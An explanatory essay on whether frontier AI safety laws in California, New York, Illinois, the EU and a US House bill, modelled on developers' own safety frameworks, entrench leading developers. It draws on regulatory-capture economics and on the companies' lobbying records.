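# Do Laws Modelled on Leading AI Developers' Safety Frameworks Entrench Those Developers?

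## How did developers' safety frameworks become law?

A safety framework is a written policy in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it tests its models for, which test results trigger safeguards, and who in the company decides. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required any of them. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes that oblige the largest developers to have such a policy, and the European Union has adopted a code of practice built around one. A bill before the US Congress would extend the duty nationwide. Turning firms' voluntary practices into legal duties in this way is usually called codification.

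The American laws apply to frontier developers, meaning firms that train models with more computing power than a legal threshold, and put heavier duties on those that also have large revenues. Some of the firms that now owe these duties invented the frameworks, so critics suspect that the laws entrench them. Entrenchment here means a lasting advantage, intended or not, for today's leading developers (the incumbents) over firms trying to join or displace them (the entrants). How plausible this is depends on what the laws require, including whether they dictate what a firm's policy must say or only require the firm to have one.

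### What a safety framework contains

Later frameworks share the general shape of Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", which Anthropic adapted from the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its own models at the time on level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or a textbook does, or if it showed a low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

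During training, Anthropic's staff would test a model for level 3 abilities every three months, and also each time its "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. They would build in a margin so that a model could not cross the level 3 threshold unnoticed between tests. If a model did reach level 3, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards ready. Before the model could be released, expert testers had to have tried and failed to get its help in causing a catastrophe. Other safeguards concerned security, above all protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and then run without the developer's controls. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training until they were.

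OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded models from low to critical in several categories of risk, and ruled out releasing any model that scored above medium with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without mitigation. Both frameworks link each threshold to a test and each test to a set of safeguards. Each company chose its own thresholds and could change them later.

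### The five instruments

The European Union acted first. Its AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure those models, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act does not require providers to write a safety framework, but the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and providers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing a framework, applying it to each covered model, and reporting to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

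Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable if they did not take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), legislators in several states then moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over that bill. Carnegie also found that the bills they wrote in California, New York and Michigan would all have required major developers to publish safety protocols. Newsom signed the Californian bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It adopts key elements of a report by an expert working group in the state, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026).

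The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. By the time it releases each new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not punish employees who disclose serious dangers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but they do not need a framework.

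Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon followed it. The bill that New York's legislature had passed in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, went further than California's law. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported at the time that the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendment repealed and replaced the whole article. The duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, include no such prohibition, so summaries of the 2025 bill misdescribe the current law on the point that matters most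 here. The Senate's online code lists the new article as effective on 1 January 2027.

The new text of New York's RAISE Act is close to a copy of California's SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) judged the differences minor but meaningful, and the convergence more important, in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports, while California allows 15 days. New York also assigns oversight to an office inside its Department of Financial Services, and requires large developers to file a statement of who owns the company before operating a frontier model in the state.

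Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify its new requirement as a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state had required. Otherwise the law follows what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file an ownership statement from 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to commission an audit start on 1 January 2028. So of the three states, only California has a framework duty in force at the end of 2026.

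The fifth instrument, the FRONTIER Act, is only a bill and binds nobody. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, putting into legislative text one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had released earlier. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and records no action after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. If Congress passed it, large developers would not need a framework until at least one year after enactment.

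Other states have similar bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports "signs of an emerging consensus" on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. That seems a fair description of the statutes, but there is much less agreement on how much safety those frameworks must provide.

### Framework and statute side by side

California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", and said that a mandate was necessary because not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence. The stated purpose was to bring lagging developers up to a practice that the major ones had begun.

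The table compares Anthropic's 2023 policy with SB 53, and then lists what the later American texts add.

| Component | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | California, SB 53 | Additions in later texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Safety levels that the company defined | Developer describes the thresholds it uses, which may have several tiers | H.R. 9925: federal minimum requirements for frameworks |
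| Evaluations | At each fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Developer describes how it assesses models and publishes summaries of results; no set test or interval | H.R. 9925: outside assessment of the very largest developers, with a report at least every six months |
| Safeguards | Stronger measures at each level; a pause if they are not ready | Developer describes its mitigations and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use; no duty to pause | H.R. 9925: outside verifiers judge whether the mitigations are adequate |
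| Security of model weights | Protection that rises with the level | Developer describes its practices for unreleased weights; no set standard | None of substance |
| Publication | By the company's choice | Compulsory, with redactions; reasons for any material change within 30 days | Illinois and H.R. 9925: yearly audit, with a public summary |
| Incident reporting | No legal duty to tell a government | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New York, Illinois and H.R. 9925: 72 hours in place of 15 days |

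The first four rows come from company practice. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework has to cover, and the ones about thresholds, mitigations, release decisions and the security of weights closely match the contents of Anthropic's policy. The law also allows for thresholds with several tiers, which fits a policy built on a series of safety levels. Developers can meet the duty to publish a transparency report by putting the required information in a "system card" or "model card", the reports that AI companies were already issuing with new models.

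New York and Illinois kept all ten topics. The federal bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no separate item on applying mitigations or on managing the risks of internal use in its text dated 22 July, although developers would still have to report on internal use to the Department of Commerce. The omission of mitigations looks like a drafting error, because a later item refers to "such mitigation" as if the earlier item were still there.

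Legislators mostly added the provisions in the last two rows, and the penalties. A company that broke a voluntary promise risked embarrassment. In California, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover. New York and Illinois raise the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. California and Illinois protect employees who take concerns to the authorities. The companies' policies contained none of this in a form that a court could enforce.

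Incident reporting is a new legal duty, but it covers less than its name suggests. Under the definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois kept this condition for both, while the federal bill, H.R. 9925, drops it, so the theft alone would be reportable. Under California's wording, a developer whose most dangerous model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service might not have to report it to the state until somebody was hurt, unless another category of incident applied.

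In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop under stated conditions, but that promise did not carry over into statute. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but leaves the decision to the developer. New York's original bill, which the legislature later replaced, came closest to a legal stopping rule.

### Requiring a framework and prescribing its content

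SB 53 requires a developer to have a safety framework and follow it, but lets the developer decide how strict the framework is. Suppose one developer treats a model as dangerous once it gives a biology student meaningful help towards a weapon, and doesn't release such a model until its safeguards pass outside tests. Another treats a model as dangerous only once it can guide a complete novice through every step, and reviews its safeguards in an internal meeting. Both comply with SB 53 if their published frameworks cover the ten required topics and they do what they wrote.

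Neither law sets a level of safety. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the thresholds it refers to are those "used by the large frontier developer". A developer can also loosen its framework after publishing it. It has to post the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, which should make a two-page framework harder to defend. Its law also has a section on rulemaking authority that may let the new office add requirements.

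Because the laws penalize a company for breaking its own framework, a company that promises more runs a greater risk of penalties. Its lawyers therefore have reason to replace firm commitments with softer ones, and the statutes do little to stop them beyond requiring the framework to cover every specified topic and the company to give reasons for changes. Publication may discourage this if customers, journalists or rivals notice when a framework gets weaker. SB 53 is too recent to show which pressure is stronger.

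The audit in Illinois does not change the basic arrangement. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) rightly describes it as a move from disclosure to "independent verification", but auditors are verifying compliance. The Illinois General Assembly required them to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. An auditor would therefore find a company compliant if it faithfully followed a lax framework.

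The European code is somewhat more prescriptive. Its safety and security chapter names risks that every signatory must examine, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and it sets out the steps of the assessment in detail. Each signatory still proposes its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, but must justify them to the AI Office.

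The FRONTIER Act, a House of Representatives bill, would go furthest. An Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and would have to review them every year. Large developers would need a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This would be extremely hard for an auditor to certify, because so little is known about either. Still, the standard comes from outside the company, so a developer that faithfully followed a candid but inadequate framework would fail it.

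On this scale the three state laws are at one end, the federal bill is near the other, and the European code is in between. Even the state laws fix a few things. All three define catastrophic risk, and the first of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could describe a minimal approach to that topic and satisfy the letter of the law. But where official standards are still thin, the industry's consensus may well be whatever the leading companies do.

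### The two charges

Critics' first charge is that much of the cost of compliance does not grow with the size of the firm, so it weighs more on an entrant with modest revenue than on an incumbent with tens of billions of dollars. A developer has to write the framework, run the evaluations, prepare the reports, staff the internal reporting channel and, in Illinois, pay the auditor. The incumbents also had most of this apparatus before any law required it, so codification makes an existing expense compulsory for them but adds a new one for entrants. The strength of the charge depends on the kind of law. Where a developer writes its own framework, it can choose a cheaper one, though it still has to pay for covering the required topics, reporting and doing what it promised. Where a regulator sets minimum requirements, an entrant has to meet them whatever they cost. If the regulator bases those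 requirements on the leaders' current practice, the entrant has to match the leaders' safety spending before it has their income.

The second charge is that the laws adopt the companies' own concept of risk. The companies' frameworks concentrate on a few sudden and very large harms, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Critics object that this is only one view of what is dangerous about AI, that the firms selling the technology chose it, and that writing it into law makes it the official view. Slower or more diffuse harms then fall outside the duty, and a developer with a different idea of safety has to explain itself in the incumbents' terms. The freedom that the state laws allow is a weaker defence against this charge, because a developer in California may set its own thresholds, but only for catastrophic risk as the legislature defined it.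 A regulator with the power to decide what frameworks must contain could in principle depart from the companies' concept of risk, but it could equally well adopt that concept in finer detail and bind everyone to it. Critics with this concern therefore have reason to watch who writes the minimum requirements at least as closely as what the statute says.

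## How could a safety law protect the firms it was modelled on?

The charge that framework laws burden entrants more than incumbents is a version of an older argument about regulation. Economists who studied regulation in the 1970s and 1980s concluded that a firm can gain from a costly rule if the rule hurts its rivals more.

### Why an industry might want a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries with enough influence to win government favours seldom take them in cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it. An industry benefits more from a rule that keeps those firms out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler hypothesised that every industry with the political power to use the state will try to control entry. He added that regulation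 will often slow the growth of new firms that do get in. New savings and loan companies, for instance, could not attract deposits by paying more than the going local rate.

The state laws don't require a licence to train a frontier model, so Stigler's study of truck weight limits is a better comparison than airline licensing. Those limits, which every American state had by the early 1930s, served a respectable public purpose because heavy trucks damage roads. Stigler compared the limits on four-wheel trucks in 48 states. They were looser where the roads were better, which fits that purpose, but also where farmers owned more trucks and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Concern for the roads doesn't explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station but 7,000 if it served two or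 more and could therefore compete with the railway.

Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained why voters often accept rules of this kind. As a government economist reviewing proposed regulations in 1976, he was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. He compared the situation to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal liquor while the bars are shut. The laws also suit officials, who Yandle thought generally prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A uniform rule makes no allowance for a firm's size.

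The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this scheme to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It suggests that developers want to head off harsher laws and protect their profits in a market where, by its account, the lead has passed among five or six companies and another ten are close behind. The institute describes these incentives but does not estimate the costs of any actual law. The competition it describes gives incumbents a motive to seek protection, but also suggests that entry was not very hard to begin with.

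### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a firm profits from making its competitors less efficient. It contrasts this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out its rivals, losing money faster than its smaller rivals do in the hope of charging more later. Rivals with higher costs produce less, so a firm that raises their costs can charge more or take a larger share of the market at once, even if no rival ever closes. The strategy may also be cheap. The paper's example is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

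Their model has one dominant firm that sets the price and a fringe of small firms that sell as much as pays them at that price. A rule that raises everyone's costs affects the dominant firm in two ways. Its own average cost goes up, but so does the price at which it can sell its present output, because the small firms now supply less. It gains if the price rises by more than its average cost. The model's supply and demand equations imply that a rule that adds c to a small firm's cost of producing one more unit raises the price by about

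c ÷ (1 + d ÷ [(1 − m) × f])

where m is the dominant firm's market share, and d and f measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. Suppose that the dominant firm has 60% of the market, d is 1 and f is 2. The price then rises by c ÷ 2.25. If the rule adds $9 to the small firms' unit cost, the price goes up by $4, and a dominant firm that pays only $3 a unit to comply comes out ahead.

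Framework laws fit this model imperfectly. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. Most of the cost of a safety framework is fixed, so c is close to zero and the price barely moves. Fixed costs matter in another way, which Salop and Scheffman also mention. If they raise average costs enough, some small firms leave and others do not enter. The case against framework laws therefore depends on whether compliance keeps firms out, or holds them back by using up money they would have spent on training models. If it does neither, the incumbents gain very little from their rivals' compliance costs.

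### The burden of a compliance programme

Let F be the yearly cost of a full compliance programme and s the amount that a firm already spends on one. The law adds F − s to the firm's costs, or nothing if the firm already spends F or more. The burden is that addition as a share of revenue:

burden = (F − s) ÷ revenue

The following case is invented, with F set at $5 million.

| Firm | Revenue | Already spends (s) | Law adds (F − s) | Burden |
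|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $20 billion | $4.5 million | $0.5 million | 0.0025% |
| Entrant | $50 million | nothing | $5 million | 10% |
| Same entrant after growth | $500 million | nothing | $5 million | 1% |

The small entrant's burden is 4,000 times the incumbent's, mostly because the incumbent has 400 times the revenue. The incumbent's existing spending accounts for the remaining factor of ten. If the incumbent had spent nothing before the law, its burden would still have been only 0.025%. A law modelled on nobody's practice would therefore also have weighed much more heavily on small firms, though copying the incumbents' frameworks makes the imbalance worse.

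The formula tends to overstate the problem. The term s should measure what a firm would spend without the law, and an entrant that sells to banks or hospitals may have to test its models for those customers anyway. F also varies between firms. A firm with one model has fewer evaluations to run than a firm with ten, and the state laws let it write a modest framework for itself.

Revenue is also an awkward basis for measuring the burden on entrants. A start-up preparing its first frontier model may have no revenue, so F as a share of revenue would be infinite, which is no use to an investor. Comparing F with the other costs of entering the market is more useful. If chips, engineers and data cost $1 billion, a $5 million programme adds 0.5%. If $50 million were enough to build a competitive model, the same programme would add 10%.

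### Costs outside the formula

Delay can hurt a firm more than the cost of the tests. Stigler cited an estimate that the administrative costs of federal reviews, including delay, made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive. If an AI developer with a year's cash left waits two months for test results, it uses up a sixth of the time it has to find customers, while an incumbent can go on selling its previous model. The state laws, however, require no approval before release, so any waiting comes from tests that the developer promised to run. The federal bill's outside judgement of adequacy looks more likely to delay a release, but it would apply only to the very largest developers, so any delay would fall on the incumbents.

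The audit duty in Illinois could create a shortage of auditors, though this is only a guess until there is a market for these audits. If few firms are competent to audit a frontier developer when the duty begins in 2028, those firms' fees will rise, and the incumbents may book them first. Salop and Scheffman describe similar effects with other inputs, citing Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive producers than for the large firms that relied on machinery.

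Legal exposure also affects large and small firms differently. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue for the invented incumbent and 0.2% for the entrant that has grown to $500 million. Both shares are small, and legal fees may well exceed the penalties. Private lawsuits could be a larger worry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who accept oversight by private certifying bodies receive, as their main reward, protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would attract only developers who take the threat of lawsuits seriously. It could also put smaller firms at a new disadvantage, because those that could not afford certification would still face lawsuits while their certified rivals were protected. Ball's answer is to authorise several certifying bodies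 and let them compete, partly on cost.

The remaining problem is with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for dangerous requests and block the people who make them. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor use in this way, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. Many open-weight developers therefore could not comply with a rule that required monitoring. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by having developers describe their own approach, but a regulator that based minimum requirements on closed developers' practices might not. Such a rule would reduce competition, because publishing the weights is one way for a newcomer to win users quickly. DeepSeek-R1, which R Street cites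 as evidence of an open market, was an open-weight release. The rule might still be justified if the model was dangerous enough. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but he acknowledged that this could change.

### Five conditions for lasting entrenchment

A law can burden entrants without giving the incumbents a lasting advantage. The charge of entrenchment is strongest when all of the following hold:

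1. Compliance is expensive beside the other costs of entry. Investors who can pay for the chips and the staff will not give up over a small addition to the bill.
2. The cost falls on entrants. A law that covers only the firms already at the top burdens nobody else.
3. Incumbents already bear most of the cost, so that the law adds little to what they spend.
4. Exemptions for small firms fail, or deter those firms from growing.
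5. The rules are hard to revise, so that a mistake in the original design persists after people have noticed it.

Existing spending by incumbents is the least essential of these, since the worked case shows that revenue alone can produce a large gap. The others matter more. For example, if compliance costs very little compared with computing power, it hardly matters how unevenly the law distributes that cost.

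An exemption can fail if its threshold stays fixed as the industry advances. Ball warns that a threshold drawn at today's frontier will soon cover a far wider range of models, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. That concern applies most directly to thresholds based on the model alone, and the revenue thresholds in the state laws partly address it. But a firm that crosses a revenue threshold takes on the full cost of compliance at once. Suppose that the invented $5 million programme becomes compulsory at $500 million in revenue, and that a firm makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. The firm would have to grow by $25 million beyond the threshold to cover the programme's cost. A slow-growing firm might prefer to stay below the threshold, while one that doubles its revenue every year would grow past that point in about a month.

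Stigler noticed that government tends to give small firms more than the market would. His example was the 1959 oil import quotas, which equalled 11.4% of daily input for the smallest refineries and 3.8% for the largest. Exemptions for small AI developers fit that pattern. But the small refineries already existed and could lobby. R Street reasonably argues that entrepreneurs who have not yet entered a market have hardly anyone to speak for them when legislators set the rules.

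Yandle argued that a rule produced by a costly political bargain is hard to reform because the people who gained from the bargain will defend it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that rulemaking procedures have grown so burdensome that agencies avoid updating their rules, and that early regulation may lock in early designs. He therefore favours relying on general law, such as liability for harm, instead of statutes about particular technologies. Yandle's own examples are a little more hopeful. New microwave, computer and satellite technology weakened AT&T's protected position in telephones, and eventually the company had more to gain in the fields that regulation barred it from entering. AI changes fast enough that a rule that suits today's leading developers could similarly become a nuisance to them within a few years.

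### Intent and proof

None of the five conditions concerns motive, and complying with a framework law would cost a new entrant the same even if all the law's supporters were sincere. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that rules which improve health or safety on balance can still harm competition. His examples are the banking reforms of 2010 and the proof of safety and effectiveness that American regulators demand for new drugs, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. Even if both had honest purposes, their effect on small firms is a separate question. R Street also grants that alliances between industry and advocates "need not be cynical", since people who build AI may share the advocates' fears.

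Entrenchment also can't be inferred from intent. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission went on to do. Similarly, an email in which an AI executive hoped that a law would hurt rivals would not establish that the law had hurt any.

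Carpenter and Moss are equally critical of inferring motives from effects. One example they criticise is the economist Kip Viscusi's 1992 discussion of an American workplace rule on cotton dust. Viscusi observed that the large firms stopped asking for changes to the rule once they complied with it, presumably because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Critics say much the same about AI developers that support framework laws. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia, because American legislation can stall at many points, or because the public likes the rule. Viscusi's explanation may be correct, but the firms' silence fits the other explanations equally well.

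Proving capture takes more than proving entrenchment. Stigler's article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although it never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler did write that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Fifty years later, a retrospective in ProMarket singled out that sentence as the prime example of his habit of overclaiming. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a stricter modern test, under which industry participation is an important part of policymaking and becomes capture when industry turns regulation towards private welfare at the public's expense. By that test, a developer that persuaded legislators to adopt a good rule would not have captured them.

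According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss require evidence that regulators abandoned the public interest at the industry's behest to establish capture. They concede that probably no case meets this standard without controversy. The closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, and they consider even that evidence weaker than people suppose. Capture would be hard to prove by this standard for laws as new as these, especially when experts disagree about how much AI safety the public interest requires. But Moss and Carpenter also conclude in their book that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional". It comes in degrees, so failing to prove the extreme case does not rule out improper industry influence.

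Capture and entrenchment can also occur separately. A strict law that prevented disasters but happened to be expensive for entrants to comply with would entrench the incumbents without being a case of capture. A weak law that developers had sponsored to prevent a stronger one might be a case of capture, yet leave entrants no worse off because its requirements would be light for them too. Olney's letter describes something like the second case. He valued the commission as protection from public hostility to railways, and said nothing about using it to keep new railways out.

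### How a common rule can help entrants

Defenders of framework laws can accept most of this reasoning and still argue that it leaves out the ways these laws help new firms. A hospital choosing between a famous developer and a newcomer cannot easily check whether either model is safe, so it falls back on reputation, which the newcomer hasn't had time to earn. If the law obliges both firms to publish their assessments and penalises them for breaking their own frameworks, the newcomer has something to offer in place of a reputation. Under a common rule, a young firm also has less need to guess what investors and customers will expect of it. The rule also protects a careful entrant from rivals, incumbents included, that would skip the tests to release first.

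Salop and Scheffman's model allows for this. They say the profits of the small firms "may rise or fall", because the higher price partly makes up for the higher cost. They also allow for measures that increase demand, which can leave customers better off even at a higher price. Whether an entrant gains depends on how much business the added trust brings in. At a profit of 20 cents on each extra dollar of sales, a $5 million programme pays for itself with $25 million of new revenue. The entrant with $500 million in revenue would have to sell 5% more, which seems possible if the law persuades cautious customers such as hospitals and banks to buy. The entrant with $50 million would have to sell 50% more, which seems very unlikely to result from a compliance statement.

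The value of the signal also depends on the law. SB 53 lets developers decide how strict their frameworks are, so a careful buyer learns only a little from a firm's compliance. A buyer would learn much more from an independent audit against an outside standard. A law requiring one could therefore do more for a newcomer's credibility, but it would also cost the newcomer more. Exempting small firms doesn't resolve this, because an exempt firm saves the money but loses the credential. It can still publish a framework, though it faces no comparable penalty for ignoring it. Voluntary certification of the kind Ball proposes would at least let a small developer decide when the credential was worth buying.

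## Did the leading developers shape these laws, and does that show capture?

The leading developers influenced these laws in at least two ways. They wrote the safety frameworks that legislators copied, and they campaigned for or against particular bills. Neither amounts to capture unless the law also works against the public interest. Two academic studies have looked for industry influence on AI policy in general, but the companies' positions on individual bills are better evidence of what they wanted from these laws.

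### What policy experts saw in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI models, and they kept the interviews anonymous. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. He then showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

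In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider. They also named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13 interviews), influence over academic research (10) and companies' control of information about their own systems (9).

In one kind of agenda-setting that bears directly on framework laws, companies promote their own practices as the default approach to regulation. Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. An executive at a US think tank told them that such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. About a year and a half later, California enacted SB 53, whose findings describe frameworks as an industry best practice, so the executive seems to have been right. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful, since self-regulation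 can be a good model.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they would avoid new spending on compliance while their competitors would have to reach the same level. This is the charge of entrenchment, though the staffer offered it as a possible motive, not as something a company had admitted.

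One of the two doubters, the think-tank executive who worried about agenda-setting, thought that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, because the incumbents now have a market worth protecting. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and by November the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The other doubter, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Higher revenue does not weaken that argument, which depends on how the cost of compliance compares with the other costs of entry.

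Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. But no such regulation was being enforced in the United States at the time, so their answer is weak evidence about the statutes that legislators passed in 2025 and 2026. The researchers also chose interviewees partly through referrals and convenience, and prompted them with a list. The figure of 15 out of 17 is therefore evidence of what informed people worried about, but doesn't measure how often companies succeeded.

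### Counting influence in the news

A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), searched 100 press articles for 27 patterns of "corporate capture" drawn from academic literature and media reports. The articles covered four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The study found 249 cases. The most common patterns involved portraying regulation as red tape or as a threat to innovation. Another prominent group involved companies breaking or contentiously interpreting laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

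Such a sample can show that journalists reported many kinds of industry influence and give some idea of which kinds they reported most, but not how common those kinds are outside the news. It leaves out any lobbying that journalists didn't discover. Companies, governments and campaigners were all arguing about regulation during the four events, so arguments against it were bound to feature heavily.

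A count of cases also does not measure results. An executive who tells a reporter that regulation stifles innovation is trying to influence policy, but the attempt may fail, and the executive may be right. Showing that the argument changed a law would require comparing the law with what legislators would otherwise have passed. None of the four events concerned the American state laws.

Still, both studies found that the industry mostly pushed for less regulation, whereas critics who allege entrenchment assume that leading firms want more. The findings and the allegation can both be true if some firms take a different position from the rest of the industry, or if a firm resists strict rules while welcoming mild ones that it already follows. Checking whether either happened requires looking at individual companies and bills.

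### What Anthropic and OpenAI supported

The two companies took the same side on only one of the four state measures below.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: framework and reporting | Endorsed it before passage | Said after passage that it could "live with it" | Law since 2025 |
| Illinois' SB 3444: protection from liability | Opposed | Supported | Stalled in May 2026 |
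| Illinois' SB 315: framework and audit | Supported | Supported | Law since July 2026 |
| Massachusetts: evaluations every four months | Split from OpenAI and Google | Warned of confusion | Senate passed a bill with AI safety rules in July 2026 |

Anthropic asked for federal rules before it endorsed SB 53. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reports that he wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard instead. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it said it still preferred federal rules but that AI development would not pause until Washington agreed on them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

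OpenAI came round to a similar strategy, sometimes called "reverse federalism", in which several states adopt matching laws that Congress can later use as a model. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, OpenAI said it had worked with California and New York to help establish a harmonised framework, and hoped the state laws would inform a national one. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Illinois legislators were pursuing a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. So the companies did more than supply an example for legislators to copy, and OpenAI, by its own account, helped spread the model from state to state.

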